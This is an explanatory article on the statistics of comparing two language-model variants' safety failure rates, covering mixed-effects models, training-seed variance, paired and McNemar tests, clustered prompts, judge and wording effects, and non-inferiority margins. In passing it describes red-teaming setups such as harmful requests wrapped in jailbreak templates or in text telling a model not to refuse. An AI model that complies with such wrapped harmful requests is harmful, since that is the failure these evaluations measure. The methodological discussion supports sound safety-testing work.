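# Testing whether one model variant is safer than another when results vary with prompts and seeds

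## The comparison, its sources of variation and the mixed model

A safety evaluation of a language model gives the model a set of test requests, has a judge (a person or, more often, another model) mark each answer as harmful or acceptable, and reports the share of harmful answers, called the failure rate. Developers use such evaluations to compare two variants of a model, such as versions trained with an old and a new recipe, or one model before and after a configuration change. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes the safety testing of deployed models as increasingly a matter of such comparisons, in which a team has to decide which candidate is safer for its own language, sector or rules, and has to test again when the models update. A measured difference may reflect a real difference between the variants, or only the choice of requests or chance variation between training runs.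 Mixed-effects models, which are regressions with several separate sources of random variation, are a standard tool for distinguishing these possibilities.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test prompts and one trained copy of each variant. Each copy answers every prompt once. Variant A gives 110 harmful answers and variant B gives 80, so the failure rates are 11% and 8%. The developer wants to know whether B is safer.

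The textbook calculation for two proportions gives the difference of 3 points a standard error of 1.3 points. A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole study many times. The difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 2%. If the variants were equally safe, about one study in fifty would show a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. The calculation leaves out two features of the study, though many teams would switch to B on this result alone. It treats the 2,000 answers as unrelated, although both variants answered the same prompts, and this makes the standard error too large. It also ignores that the developer trained each variant only once, which can make the standard error far too small.

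### Where the variation comes from

Prompts are the most visible source of variation. Some requests get a refusal from almost any model, and others, such as a harmful request inside a clever piece of fiction, get past most models, so a different thousand prompts would have given different failure rates.

The wording of a prompt can affect safety results even when its content stays the same. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares five forms of the same requests, using the same five for every model. A single form exposed only about 53% of the unsafe behaviour that the five exposed together, and reaching 85% took about three forms. Some of this difference could come from random variation in the answers, so the study also sampled the standard form repeatedly to measure how often the safety label changed with the wording fixed.

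The next source of variation is the training seed, the random number that fixes a model's starting weights, the order of its training data, or both. Running one recipe with two seeds yields two checkpoints, or different sets of trained weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) varies two such seeds. The pretraining seed governs the long first stage of training on general text, and the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples in the later stage, where the model learns to refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) ran three recipes for one 8-billion-parameter model with two seeds each. The rate of harmful answers differed between seeds by up to 2.3 points, which is most of the 3 points that separate A from B, although this is the largest gap over many stages of training and a typical one is smaller.

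*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that concluding recipe B is worse than recipe A from one run of each assumes that a second run of A would get the same score as the first. Later runs with different seeds showed that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance behind the usual error bar. The paper studied reasoning in a low-resource language, so this ratio may not hold for safety, but single-run safety comparisons rely on the same assumption.

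Even a single checkpoint can refuse a request once and comply the next time, because language models normally pick each next word at random from a set of likely ones. A second random number, the sampling seed, determines the picks. Chang and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers to every prompt. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this variation between answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise.

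The last source of variation is the judge. A strict judge raises both variants' failure rates, but one that tends to score B's style of refusal as a failure raises only B's. Adding more prompts will not reveal this bias.

### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

The variant is a fixed effect because the developer chose both variants on purpose and the goal is to estimate the difference between them. Individual prompts are of interest only as examples of the many similar requests that users might send. A mixed model therefore treats each prompt's deviation from the average as a random effect, meaning a draw from a population of such deviations. The variance of that population is called a variance component.

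Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on how far the conclusion should reach. According to the glossary of the statistics package Stata, a factor is fixed when the inference covers only the levels in the study. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this reasoning to a safety benchmark, treating items and prompt wordings as random because the result should hold for items and wordings that someone else might have drawn. Judge models are fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of judges.

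Factors can also be crossed or nested. Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as prompts and variants do when both variants answer all 1,000 prompts. A factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. Training seeds are normally nested in variants, because the checkpoint from recipe A with seed 42 and the checkpoint from recipe B with seed 42 often have nothing in common except the seed number. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses both arrangements, with sampled answers nested in test scenarios and the same judges crossed with all of them. The experiment by Chang and colleagues has two levels of nesting, with two post-training runs within each of three pretraining runs within each of 25 data recipes, for a total of 150 models.

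Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn against analysing crossed factors as if they were nested, which can produce far too many false positives. In psychology, this mistake usually occurs when all participants respond to the same words or faces and the analysis ignores the variation between those words or faces.

### The model

For one wording and one judge, the comparison of A and B fits into a single equation:

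```
y = μ + β·variant + prompt + (variant × prompt)
      + seed within variant + (seed × prompt) + residual
```

The outcome y is 100 for a harmful answer and 0 for an acceptable one, so averages are failure rates in percent. "Variant" is 0 for A and 1 for B, so μ is the failure rate of A and β is the change from A to B, which the developer estimates at −3 points. Both μ and β are fixed. The other terms are random with mean zero, and their draws are assumed to be independent.

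- The prompt effect, with variance σ²_p, makes a request harder or easier for both variants alike.
- The variant × prompt effect, with variance σ²_vp for each variant, covers uneven changes. Recipe B may have added many refusals about drugs and none about fraud.
- The seed effect, σ²_seed, makes one checkpoint laxer overall than the average of its recipe.
- The seed × prompt effect, σ²_sp, gives a checkpoint weak spots of its own, the phenomenon in the title of the paper by Chang and colleagues.
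- The residual, σ²_e, is the luck of the sampled answer.

Treating a yes-or-no outcome as an ordinary measurement is an approximation. It works well enough for averages over many answers but gets worse as failures become rare.

The design determines whether the data can separate these terms. With one answer per prompt, the seed × prompt and residual terms merge into a single noise term, which does little harm. With one checkpoint per variant, the seed effect merges with β, which is a more serious problem. If B's checkpoint is 3 points better, we can't tell from the 2,000 answers whether its recipe is better or its seed was lucky.

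Software usually fits the model by maximum likelihood (ML) or restricted maximum likelihood (REML). ML finds the fixed effects and variance components that make the data most probable. With few seeds, its estimate of the seed variance is too low on average, because checkpoints lie closer to their own average than to the true mean of their recipe. Suppose the developer trains three checkpoints of each variant, with failure rates of 9, 11 and 13% for A and 6, 8 and 10% for B, and the seed is the only source of noise. The squared deviations from the two variant averages add up to 16. ML divides this by six, the number of checkpoints, which gives a seed variance of 2.7. REML divides by four, because two averages were estimated from the same data, which gives 4. The standard error of the difference between A and B is then 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 under ML. The correction is trivial for a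 variance estimated from a thousand prompts.

Messing uses REML, through the R package lme4. REML likelihoods are comparable only between models with the same fixed effects, so testing β by comparing the likelihoods of the models with and without it requires ML.

### How precise is the difference?

Let each variant have S checkpoints, and every checkpoint answer the same P prompts R times. The natural estimate of β is B's average outcome minus A's.

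Write out the two averages term by term. Both contain μ, which the subtraction removes. Both also contain the average of the same P prompt effects, with the same weights, and so this drops out too, whatever the size of σ²_p. What each variant keeps is an average of P variant × prompt effects, of S seed effects, of S·P seed × prompt effects and of S·P·R residuals. The variance of an average of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n. The two variants contribute independent draws, so their variances add and every term gets a factor of 2:

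```
Var(estimate of β) = 2σ²_vp/P + 2σ²_seed/S + 2σ²_sp/(SP) + 2σ²_e/(SPR)
```

The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. Judd and colleagues give an equivalent expression for experiments in which each participant works under one condition and all participants respond to the same targets. Here, checkpoints correspond to participants and prompts correspond to targets.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose that, in squared percentage points, σ²_p is 300, σ²_vp is 40, σ²_seed is 2.25, σ²_sp is 40 and σ²_e is 480. They add up to about 860, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a failure rate near 9.5%. The seed variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points between checkpoints of one recipe. For the developer's study, with S = 1, P = 1,000 and R = 1, the four terms are 0.08, 4.5, 0.08 and 0.96. They sum to 5.62, which gives a standard error of 2.4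 points, so the observed gap is only 1.3 standard errors and the p-value is about 21%. Seeds account for about 0.25% of the variance of a single answer but 80% of the variance of the difference, because averaging over prompts shrinks the other terms and leaves the seed term unchanged.

The same numbers show what extra money buys. The last three designs in the table all use 5,000 answers per variant.

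| Checkpoints per variant | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.09 |

Even with infinitely many prompts, the single-checkpoint design could not get below 2.12 points, because P does not appear in the term 2σ²_seed/S. Judd and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If one of the two samples stays fixed, enlarging the other raises power, but generally to a limit below one. This also applies in reverse, so a developer with fifty seeds and ten prompts would be limited by the term 2σ²_vp/P, which more seeds do not reduce. In practice checkpoints are scarcer than prompts, since each requires a training run, and an experiment with eight trained models in two recipes has an S of only 4.

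Published error bars sometimes miss this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data with and without a small share of unsafe images, using five training seeds per condition, and measured each model with five generation seeds. For the condition without unsafe training images, the 25 measured rates had a standard deviation of 2.68 points, with 55% of the variance due to the training seed, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 16.7 to 18.8% unsafe outputs. That width fits 25 independent measurements, but these came from only five training runs. Dividing the training seed's share of the variance by five gives a standard error of at least 0.9 points, while the interval implies about 0.5. The difference between the conditions still holds, because even an interval twice as wide would lie below the other condition's 21.5 to 22.1%. In that other condition, the training seed accounted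 for only 6% of a much smaller variance, so the seed variance of one training recipe can be a poor estimate of another's.

A seed effect can cancel, as the prompt effect does, if the design crosses seeds with variants. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call a study paired when the changed model and the baseline start from the same pretrained checkpoint. A lucky checkpoint then helps both models, leaving the variation in the effect of the change across checkpoints. They assume no correlation between models trained entirely separately, and the nested equation above makes the same assumption.

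The wording and the judge are fixed in the equation, so the result holds only for that wording and that judge. If the developer wants to generalize over wordings, the mixed model needs further terms. A wording that makes all models equally laxer cancels out of the difference between A and B, as a hard prompt does, but the effect of a wording that suits B better than A remains, and only testing more wordings can average it out. For scores of individual models, Messing shows by simulation that intervals which omit the variance from wording and judge become less trustworthy as the number of items grows, because the interval narrows while the omitted error does not shrink.

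### Three meanings of "safer"

The developer now has several standard errors for the same 3-point gap, and each applies to a different claim. "B is safer than A" can mean that these two checkpoints differ on these 1,000 prompts, that these two checkpoints differ on prompts like these, or that the two training recipes differ on prompts like these.

| Claim | What must be random | Standard error, 1 answer per prompt | Standard error, 20 answers per prompt |
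|---|---|---|---|
| These checkpoints, these prompts | Sampled answers | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| These checkpoints, prompts like these | Sampled answers and prompts, with all prompt interactions | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| These recipes, prompts like these | Sampled answers, prompts and training seeds, with all interactions | 2.37 | 2.17 |

If the checkpoints and prompts are both fixed, only the residual term contributes uncertainty, and with enough repeated answers the difference between the variants can be estimated to any precision. Wang accepts this narrow reading when only those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list. A company that must refuse an agreed list of requests would be in the same position. Most evaluations are not, and for them Wang insists on counting the data noise as well. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between benchmark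 accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

When prompts are treated as random, the mixed model includes variant × prompt and seed × prompt terms. These two terms can't be separated with a single checkpoint per variant, but only their sum matters for a claim about the two checkpoints. Extending the claim from checkpoints to recipes is more expensive because it requires training each variant several times. Sellam and colleagues describe this as a move from the artifact, one particular trained model, to the procedure that created it, and they released 25 retrained copies of the language model BERT so that others could study the procedure.

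The claim the developer needs depends on the decision. If the company will deploy exactly the checkpoint it tested, the second row is enough. The gap there is 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence for B with this wording and this judge. The seed may have been lucky, but users will get the same model that was tested. If the company will retrain B on fresh data or publish the recipe as a safety improvement, it needs the third row, where a gap of 3 points is weak evidence. The 2.37 in that row also depends on an invented seed variance, which the developer could not have estimated from one checkpoint per variant.

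### Which hypothesis?

Two tests on the same mixed model are easy to confuse. The test on β compares the variants. If β is zero, the recipes are equally safe on average. The test on σ²_seed compares checkpoints within a variant. If σ²_seed is zero, all runs of a recipe have the same overall failure rate. Either parameter can be zero without the other, so a small p-value for seeds is no evidence that B is safer. In the example with rates of 9, 11 and 13% against 6, 8 and 10%, seeds matter, and B may still be the better recipe. Two recipes could also both give 8% on every run, with no seed variance and no difference between them. The test on σ²_seed is harder to get right because a variance cannot be negative. Zero therefore lies at the edge of its range, where the existing theory fails, as Ekvall and Bottai (2025) point out in *Uniform inference in linear mixed models*.

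The test of β can be two-sided or one-sided. A two-sided test has the null hypothesis β = 0, and a large difference in either direction is evidence against it. The developer wants to know whether B is safer than A, so a one-sided test is suitable. Its null hypothesis is β ≥ 0, meaning that B is no safer than A, and only a markedly lower failure rate for B is evidence against it. Sellam and colleagues recommend the equivalent test for a performance score, with the null hypothesis that the new procedure brings no improvement. When the estimate falls in the expected direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, here 10% instead of 21%. The developer has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing it afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

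A large p-value does not show that the variants are equally safe, because a study that is too small or too noisy also produces one. A test with twenty prompts would rarely find a difference between two models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports an interval containing zero for the difference between a Gemini model and Qwen3.6-27B, and does not claim that either is safer. That interval would not have justified claiming that they are equally safe.

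Often, though, a developer only needs to show that B is no worse than A on safety, because B is cheaper or more helpful. This calls for a non-inferiority test, in which the developer sets a margin in advance, the largest rise in failures that would be tolerable, say 3 points. The null hypothesis becomes β ≥ 3, meaning that B is worse by at least the margin. The test rejects it at the one-sided 5% level if the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below 3 (with few seeds the multiplier has to be larger). Suppose B had come out half a point worse than A. For the two checkpoints on prompts like these, the upper limit would be 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.06, or 2.2 points, and B would pass. For the recipes the limit would be 4.4 points and B would fail, although the ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

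*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, with a 3-point margin and a one-sided 5% level. It studies a shortcut that speeds up some language models by running fewer of their internal subnetworks. On 889 held-out requests, each placed inside a text telling the model not to refuse, the shortcut raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points on three models. The researchers' repair reduced the rise to between 0.6 and 2.6 points, and the repaired version passed as non-inferior to the original on two of the three models. An estimated rise of 2.6 points could pass only with a standard error below a quarter of a point. Both configurations used the same trained weights, so the seed effect cancels, and the claim concerns these models on requests like these. A 3-point margin on 889 requests allows about 27 more harmful answers, and no calculation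 can settle whether that much added harm is acceptable.

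## Two checkpoints answering the same prompts

Suppose the developer again has one checkpoint of each variant, but this time each checkpoint answers the same 500 prompts ten times. Every prompt then has a failure rate for A and another for B. Averaged over the prompts, A fails 12% of the time and B 10%. The per-prompt rates have a standard deviation of 25 points for each variant, because both models refuse most prompts every time and comply with a few almost every time. The correlation between A's rates and B's rates is 0.8, so a prompt that makes A fail usually makes B fail too.

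Someone who saw only the averages and standard deviations would calculate a standard error of 25/√500, or 1.12 points, for each average and combine the two as if the checkpoints had answered unrelated prompts. The standard error of the gap would then be √(1.12² + 1.12²), or 1.58 points. The 2-point gap would be 1.3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 21%.

The per-prompt data allow a better calculation. Subtract A's rate from B's on each prompt. The 500 differences still average −2 points, but they vary much less than the rates do:

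```
Var(difference) = 25² + 25² − 2 × 0.8 × 25 × 25 = 250
standard error  = √(250/500) = 0.71 points
```

The same gap is now 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.5%. The unpaired calculation allows for the chance that B got easier requests, which is impossible here because both variants got the same set. With separate sets, each variant would need 2,500 prompts to reduce the standard error to 0.71 points.

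*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) largely introduced paired tests, an older method, to language-model evaluation, and recommends them whenever two models answer the same questions. The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between the two models' question scores, and is zero when the scores are uncorrelated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. The correlation of 0.8 in the example is higher partly because each score is an average of ten answers. Averaging reduces the random variation in single answers, which is unrelated between the two models and lowers the correlation. If each checkpoint had answered each prompt only once, the correlation would be about 0.5.

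With one answer per prompt, the paired analysis counts the prompts on which only one model fails, because prompts on which both or neither fail give no information about which model is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test for this that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. If the models are equally good, each prompt that only one of them fails is like a fair coin toss. Take the 1,000-prompt study with 110 failures for A and 80 for B, and suppose that both models fail on 39 prompts. Then only A fails on 71 prompts and only B fails on 41. In 112 fair tosses, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 0.6%. The standard error of the difference in failure rates is √112/1,000, or 1.06 percentage points, which matches the earlier result for those two checkpoints on prompts like these.

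### The mixed model gives the same answer

In the mixed model, the prompt effect is the only random term that A and B share, so its variance equals the covariance of their rates, 0.8 × 25 × 25 = 500 squared points. Each variant's rates have a total variance of 625, and the remaining 125 comes from the variant × prompt effect (which here includes the seed × prompt effect) and the average of ten residuals. The prompt effect cancels in the difference between A and B, so with 500 prompts the standard error is √(2 × 125/500), or 0.71 points again.

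The mixed model and the paired t-test agree whenever the design is balanced and the software estimates both variance components as nonzero. REML then estimates β as the mean of the per-prompt differences and the unshared variance as half their sample variance. The t-statistic equals the paired t-statistic and has the same 499 degrees of freedom (the amount of independent information behind the standard error). The mixed model is more useful when the data are unbalanced, for example when a judge fails to return a label for some answers.

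The model has to include both the shared prompt effect and the variant × prompt effect. Leaving out the shared prompt effect returns the standard error to 1.58 points. If all 10,000 answers are fitted without the variant × prompt effect, ten answers to one prompt count as ten separate pieces of evidence about the variants, and the standard error comes out too small, at 0.42 points. Collecting more answers to the same 500 prompts would push that figure towards zero but would hardly change the true uncertainty about other prompts.

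Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, made a version of the first mistake and then corrected it. The data were six open models' answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. A mixed model with a random effect only for subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models, close to the unpaired value. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired test of the top and bottom models. These last two figures differ slightly because the mixed model estimates one residual variance from all six models, while the paired test uses only the two models it compares.

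Even that discrepancy changed one result. Six models make 15 pairs, so Mandujano Reyes lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033. Under the paired tests, five pairs passed the ordinary threshold and three passed the stricter one. Under the mixed model, one of those three missed the stricter threshold, with a p-value of 0.0034. A developer choosing among several candidate variants also needs this kind of correction. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests on the six pairs produced at least one false difference 19% of the time.

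### Prompts that come in groups

The standard error of 0.71 points assumes that the 500 prompts are independent draws. Safety test sets often break this assumption, because their writers translate one request into several languages or place it inside several jailbreak templates. Five versions of one request provide less information than five different requests.

Miller handles such groups, or clusters, with a correction from the social sciences. The ordinary variance of an average counts only each question's own deviation from the mean. The clustered version also adds the product of the deviations for every two questions in the same cluster:

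```
SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)
                 summed over all i ≠ j in the same cluster
```

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products average out to about zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

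| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | Translations of one maths question | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A benchmark with a ratio of 3 is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. DROP and RACE-H have the same structure but very different ratios, so the ratio is hard to guess without computing it.

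These ratios apply to the score of one model. In a comparison, the effect of a passage that is equally hard for both models cancels out, so the correction should use the per-prompt differences. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 requests, each written in five languages, and the differences within one request have a correlation of 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The standard error rises from 0.71 to 1.05 points and the p-value from 0.5% to about 6%.

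A mixed model can make the same correction if it includes a variant × request effect. A request effect that both variants share is not enough, because it cancels out in the difference between them. The model Mandujano Reyes fitted has only a shared effect for each cluster, so its standard errors for differences do not account for this kind of clustering.

### How many answers per prompt

The unshared variance of 125 has two parts. One is a real difference in how the variants react to particular prompts, and the other is luck left over from sampling only ten answers. With an average failure rate of 11%, a single yes-or-no answer has a total variance of about 980 squared points. Together with the variance of 625 for averages of ten answers, this implies a residual variance of about 390. A tenth of that, 39, remains in each average, so the variant × prompt variance is about 86. The standard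 error for other numbers of answers follows:

| Answers per prompt | Unpaired SE (points) | Paired SE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 1.53 | 0.59 |

Repeated sampling does little for the unpaired analysis, where differences between prompts dominate. In the paired analysis it removes most of what is left.

Wang tested whether real models behave this way by measuring paired differences between all pairs of models on many benchmarks. Prediction noise, which comes from sampling the answers, usually exceeded data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, and an unpaired comparison with one answer to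 each has a standard error of 6 points. Pairing the results by question or averaging over multiple answers alone reduces it to 4 points, and doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2. The smallest statistically significant gap then falls from 12 points to between 2 and 4.

Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between data noise and prediction noise was even larger here, with data noise only about a sixth of prediction noise. With pairing alone, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

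Wang also found a rule of thumb for judging published comparisons. When each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the gap is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), the textbook standard error of a single score, where p is one model's score and N is the number of questions. The rule works because about half of the variance of an answer in Wang's data lies between questions and half within them. Pairing removes the between-question half for both models, and the two within-question halves add up to about the variance of one model's answers. For the running example, the rule gives 1.40 points, against 1.38 in the table. However, all of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and the variance of refusals may split differently.

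Wang recommends averaging several answers per prompt in most controlled experiments where the expected effect is small. Miller notes that further answers add little once the prediction noise left in the averages is far below the data noise. By Miller's sample-size formula, the developer in the example needs about 490 prompts with ten answers each, or about 1,880 prompts with one answer each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the 5% level. The second design uses fewer than half as many answers, so repeated sampling is mainly useful when good prompts are scarce.

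Reporting data noise separately requires subtracting the leftover luck, as in the step from 125 to 86 above. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of data noise on MATH500 with five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The standard error of the gap doesn't need the correction, because the leftover luck is part of the measured average.

Miller advises against trying to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang observed a similar trade-off on a code-reasoning benchmark,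 where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so the test may no longer describe the model as people will use it.

### Refusals that change between samples

Larsen (2025) measured prediction noise on safety prompts directly in *The Instability of Safety*. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five sampling seeds, giving 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

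Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. These percentages reflect both random sampling and changes in temperature. When only the seed varied, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Part of the instability comes from using three labels. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

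A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature 0, where it should always pick its most likely word, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can alter the text. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also adds noise, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical.

To see what a single answer per prompt is worth, Larsen compared it with the majority label over all five seeds, for Llama 3.1 8B:

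| Temperature | Agreement, 1 answer | Agreement, 3 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

With results pooled over temperatures, a single answer agreed with the majority of all 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. The single answer is one of those 20, which slightly inflates the agreement. Larsen concludes from these results that single-answer safety tests are unreliable and recommends at least three answers per prompt.

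That conclusion holds for individual prompts, such as a list of the requests that a model fails, but not for averages. Some prompts look worse than they are and others look better, so the errors partly cancel, and an error rate of 7.5% on single prompts does not put the failure rate off by 7.5 points. Suppose that one prompt in five were a pure coin toss and the rest always gave the same result. In one pass over 876 prompts, chance would typically move a model's failure rate by 0.8 points and the gap between two models by 1.1 points. The paired standard error already includes this noise, which adds to the spread of the per-prompt differences. Because the errors have no preferred direction, they can hide a small gap between variants but do not bias the comparison, as long as both variants run at the same temperature.

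Accuracy tests by Kübler and colleagues show that a model's average score can change by very different amounts even when similar shares of its answers change score. They first ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings on about 25,000 questions. The score changed on 1.31% of the questions, and the average moved by 0.02 points. They then tested versions that store some of the model's numbers at lower precision. One version changed 8.7% of the scores and left the average essentially unchanged, while another changed 9.0% and lowered the average by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.002%.

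The average failure rate can be the wrong measure when users retry their requests. A model that fails 10% of the time on every prompt has the same average as one that always fails on the same 10% of prompts and never on the rest. But if a user tries each request 20 times, the first model gives at least one harmful answer to 88% of requests and the second to 10%. On prompts where a model had complied at least once in the 20 answers, Larsen estimated that a user would need a median of two tries to get it to comply. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that comparisons between models changed when it replaced a shallow benchmark with many answers per prompt. A developer who worries about persistent attackers can score each prompt by whether any of 20 answers was harmful and run the same paired analysis on that outcome.

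### What a generalized mixed model adds

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, fits generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). Generalized linear mixed models work on a transformed scale so that predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The publication estimates both benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions asked, and generalized accuracy, which covers all questions like them.

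NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, starts with the usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. This is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the variation from sampling the questions.

For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, averaging repeated answers narrowed the intervals and the generalized mixed model narrowed them further, while the estimates stayed similar. The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, usually that, on the transformed scale, question difficulties follow a normal distribution and differences between the tested models have a simple form. NIST reports the gain for well-specified mixed models and notes that the method offers some ways to check the fit. These intervals are for each tested model's own accuracy. In a balanced comparison of two checkpoints,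 the gain may be smaller because the paired differences already remove the shared difficulty of the prompts.

The variance estimates can be as useful as the intervals. Models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to check for validity. NIST found that results varied more from question to question on the table problems and more between repeated answers to the same question on the logic problems. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table task and repeat answers on the logic task.

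### The limit of one checkpoint per variant

All these methods estimate the gap between two particular checkpoints. Adding prompts or answers cannot separate β from the chance effects of the two training seeds. The REML likelihood is the same for every value of the seed variance, so any estimate of that variance the software prints is arbitrary.

If checkpoints of one recipe differed by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier invented example, the standard error for a claim about the recipes would be √(0.5 + 4.5), or 2.2 points instead of 0.71. The 2-point gap would then be 0.9 standard errors instead of 2.8. Differences of this size are realistic. Chang and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.1 points from the post-training seed and 2.7 from the base model, compared with 0.15 from sampled answers. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), repeated evaluation of one checkpoint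 typically gave an error of about 0.6 points on large test sets, while three training seeds of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500.

In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples changed the test result by 0.010. The change was significant, with an interval that excluded zero, but it came from one training run for each training-set size. The effect disappeared when the team retrained the models with three new seeds.

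## A safety benchmark with several prompt wordings and judges

So far the developer has used one wording and one judge, and every result holds only for that combination. Another team that phrased the requests differently or gave the judge different instructions might get different failure rates from the same two checkpoints. Rewording a request makes the model write a new answer, while rewording the judge's instructions changes only the verdicts. A mixed model handles both cases the same way, by giving each wording and each judge its own effect and allowing each to interact with the prompts and with the variants.

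### How far judges and wordings move a safety score

Messing measured these effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. Four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, each answered 36 requests, three from each of 12 hazard categories. Three responses were lost, leaving 141 items, each a request paired with its answer. Three judge models marked every item as safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 verdicts. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

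The mixed model has fixed effects for judge and temperature, and random effects for item, wording, and five two-way interactions, such as item × judge. Messing fitted it by REML and then projected the variance of the average safe rate by dividing each variance component by the number of its levels in the average. Messing calls the result total evaluation error, by analogy with "total survey error" in opinion research. It includes error from the choices made in setting up the measurement as well as from the sampling of items.

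| Source | Share of the variance of the average safe rate |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

Wording affected individual judges, even though its share of the variance is tiny. It made some judges stricter and others laxer, and these shifts nearly cancelled across the panel. The published shares describe an average over three judges and five wordings, which contains 15 wording × judge effects, each being the shift that one wording causes in one judge's verdicts. A benchmark with one judge and one wording contains only one such shift, so the wording × judge contribution to the variance is 15 times as large, while the judge contribution is only three times as large. Scaling the published shares this way makes wording × judge the largest source of error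 in the single-judge, single-wording benchmark, at nearly half of the total.

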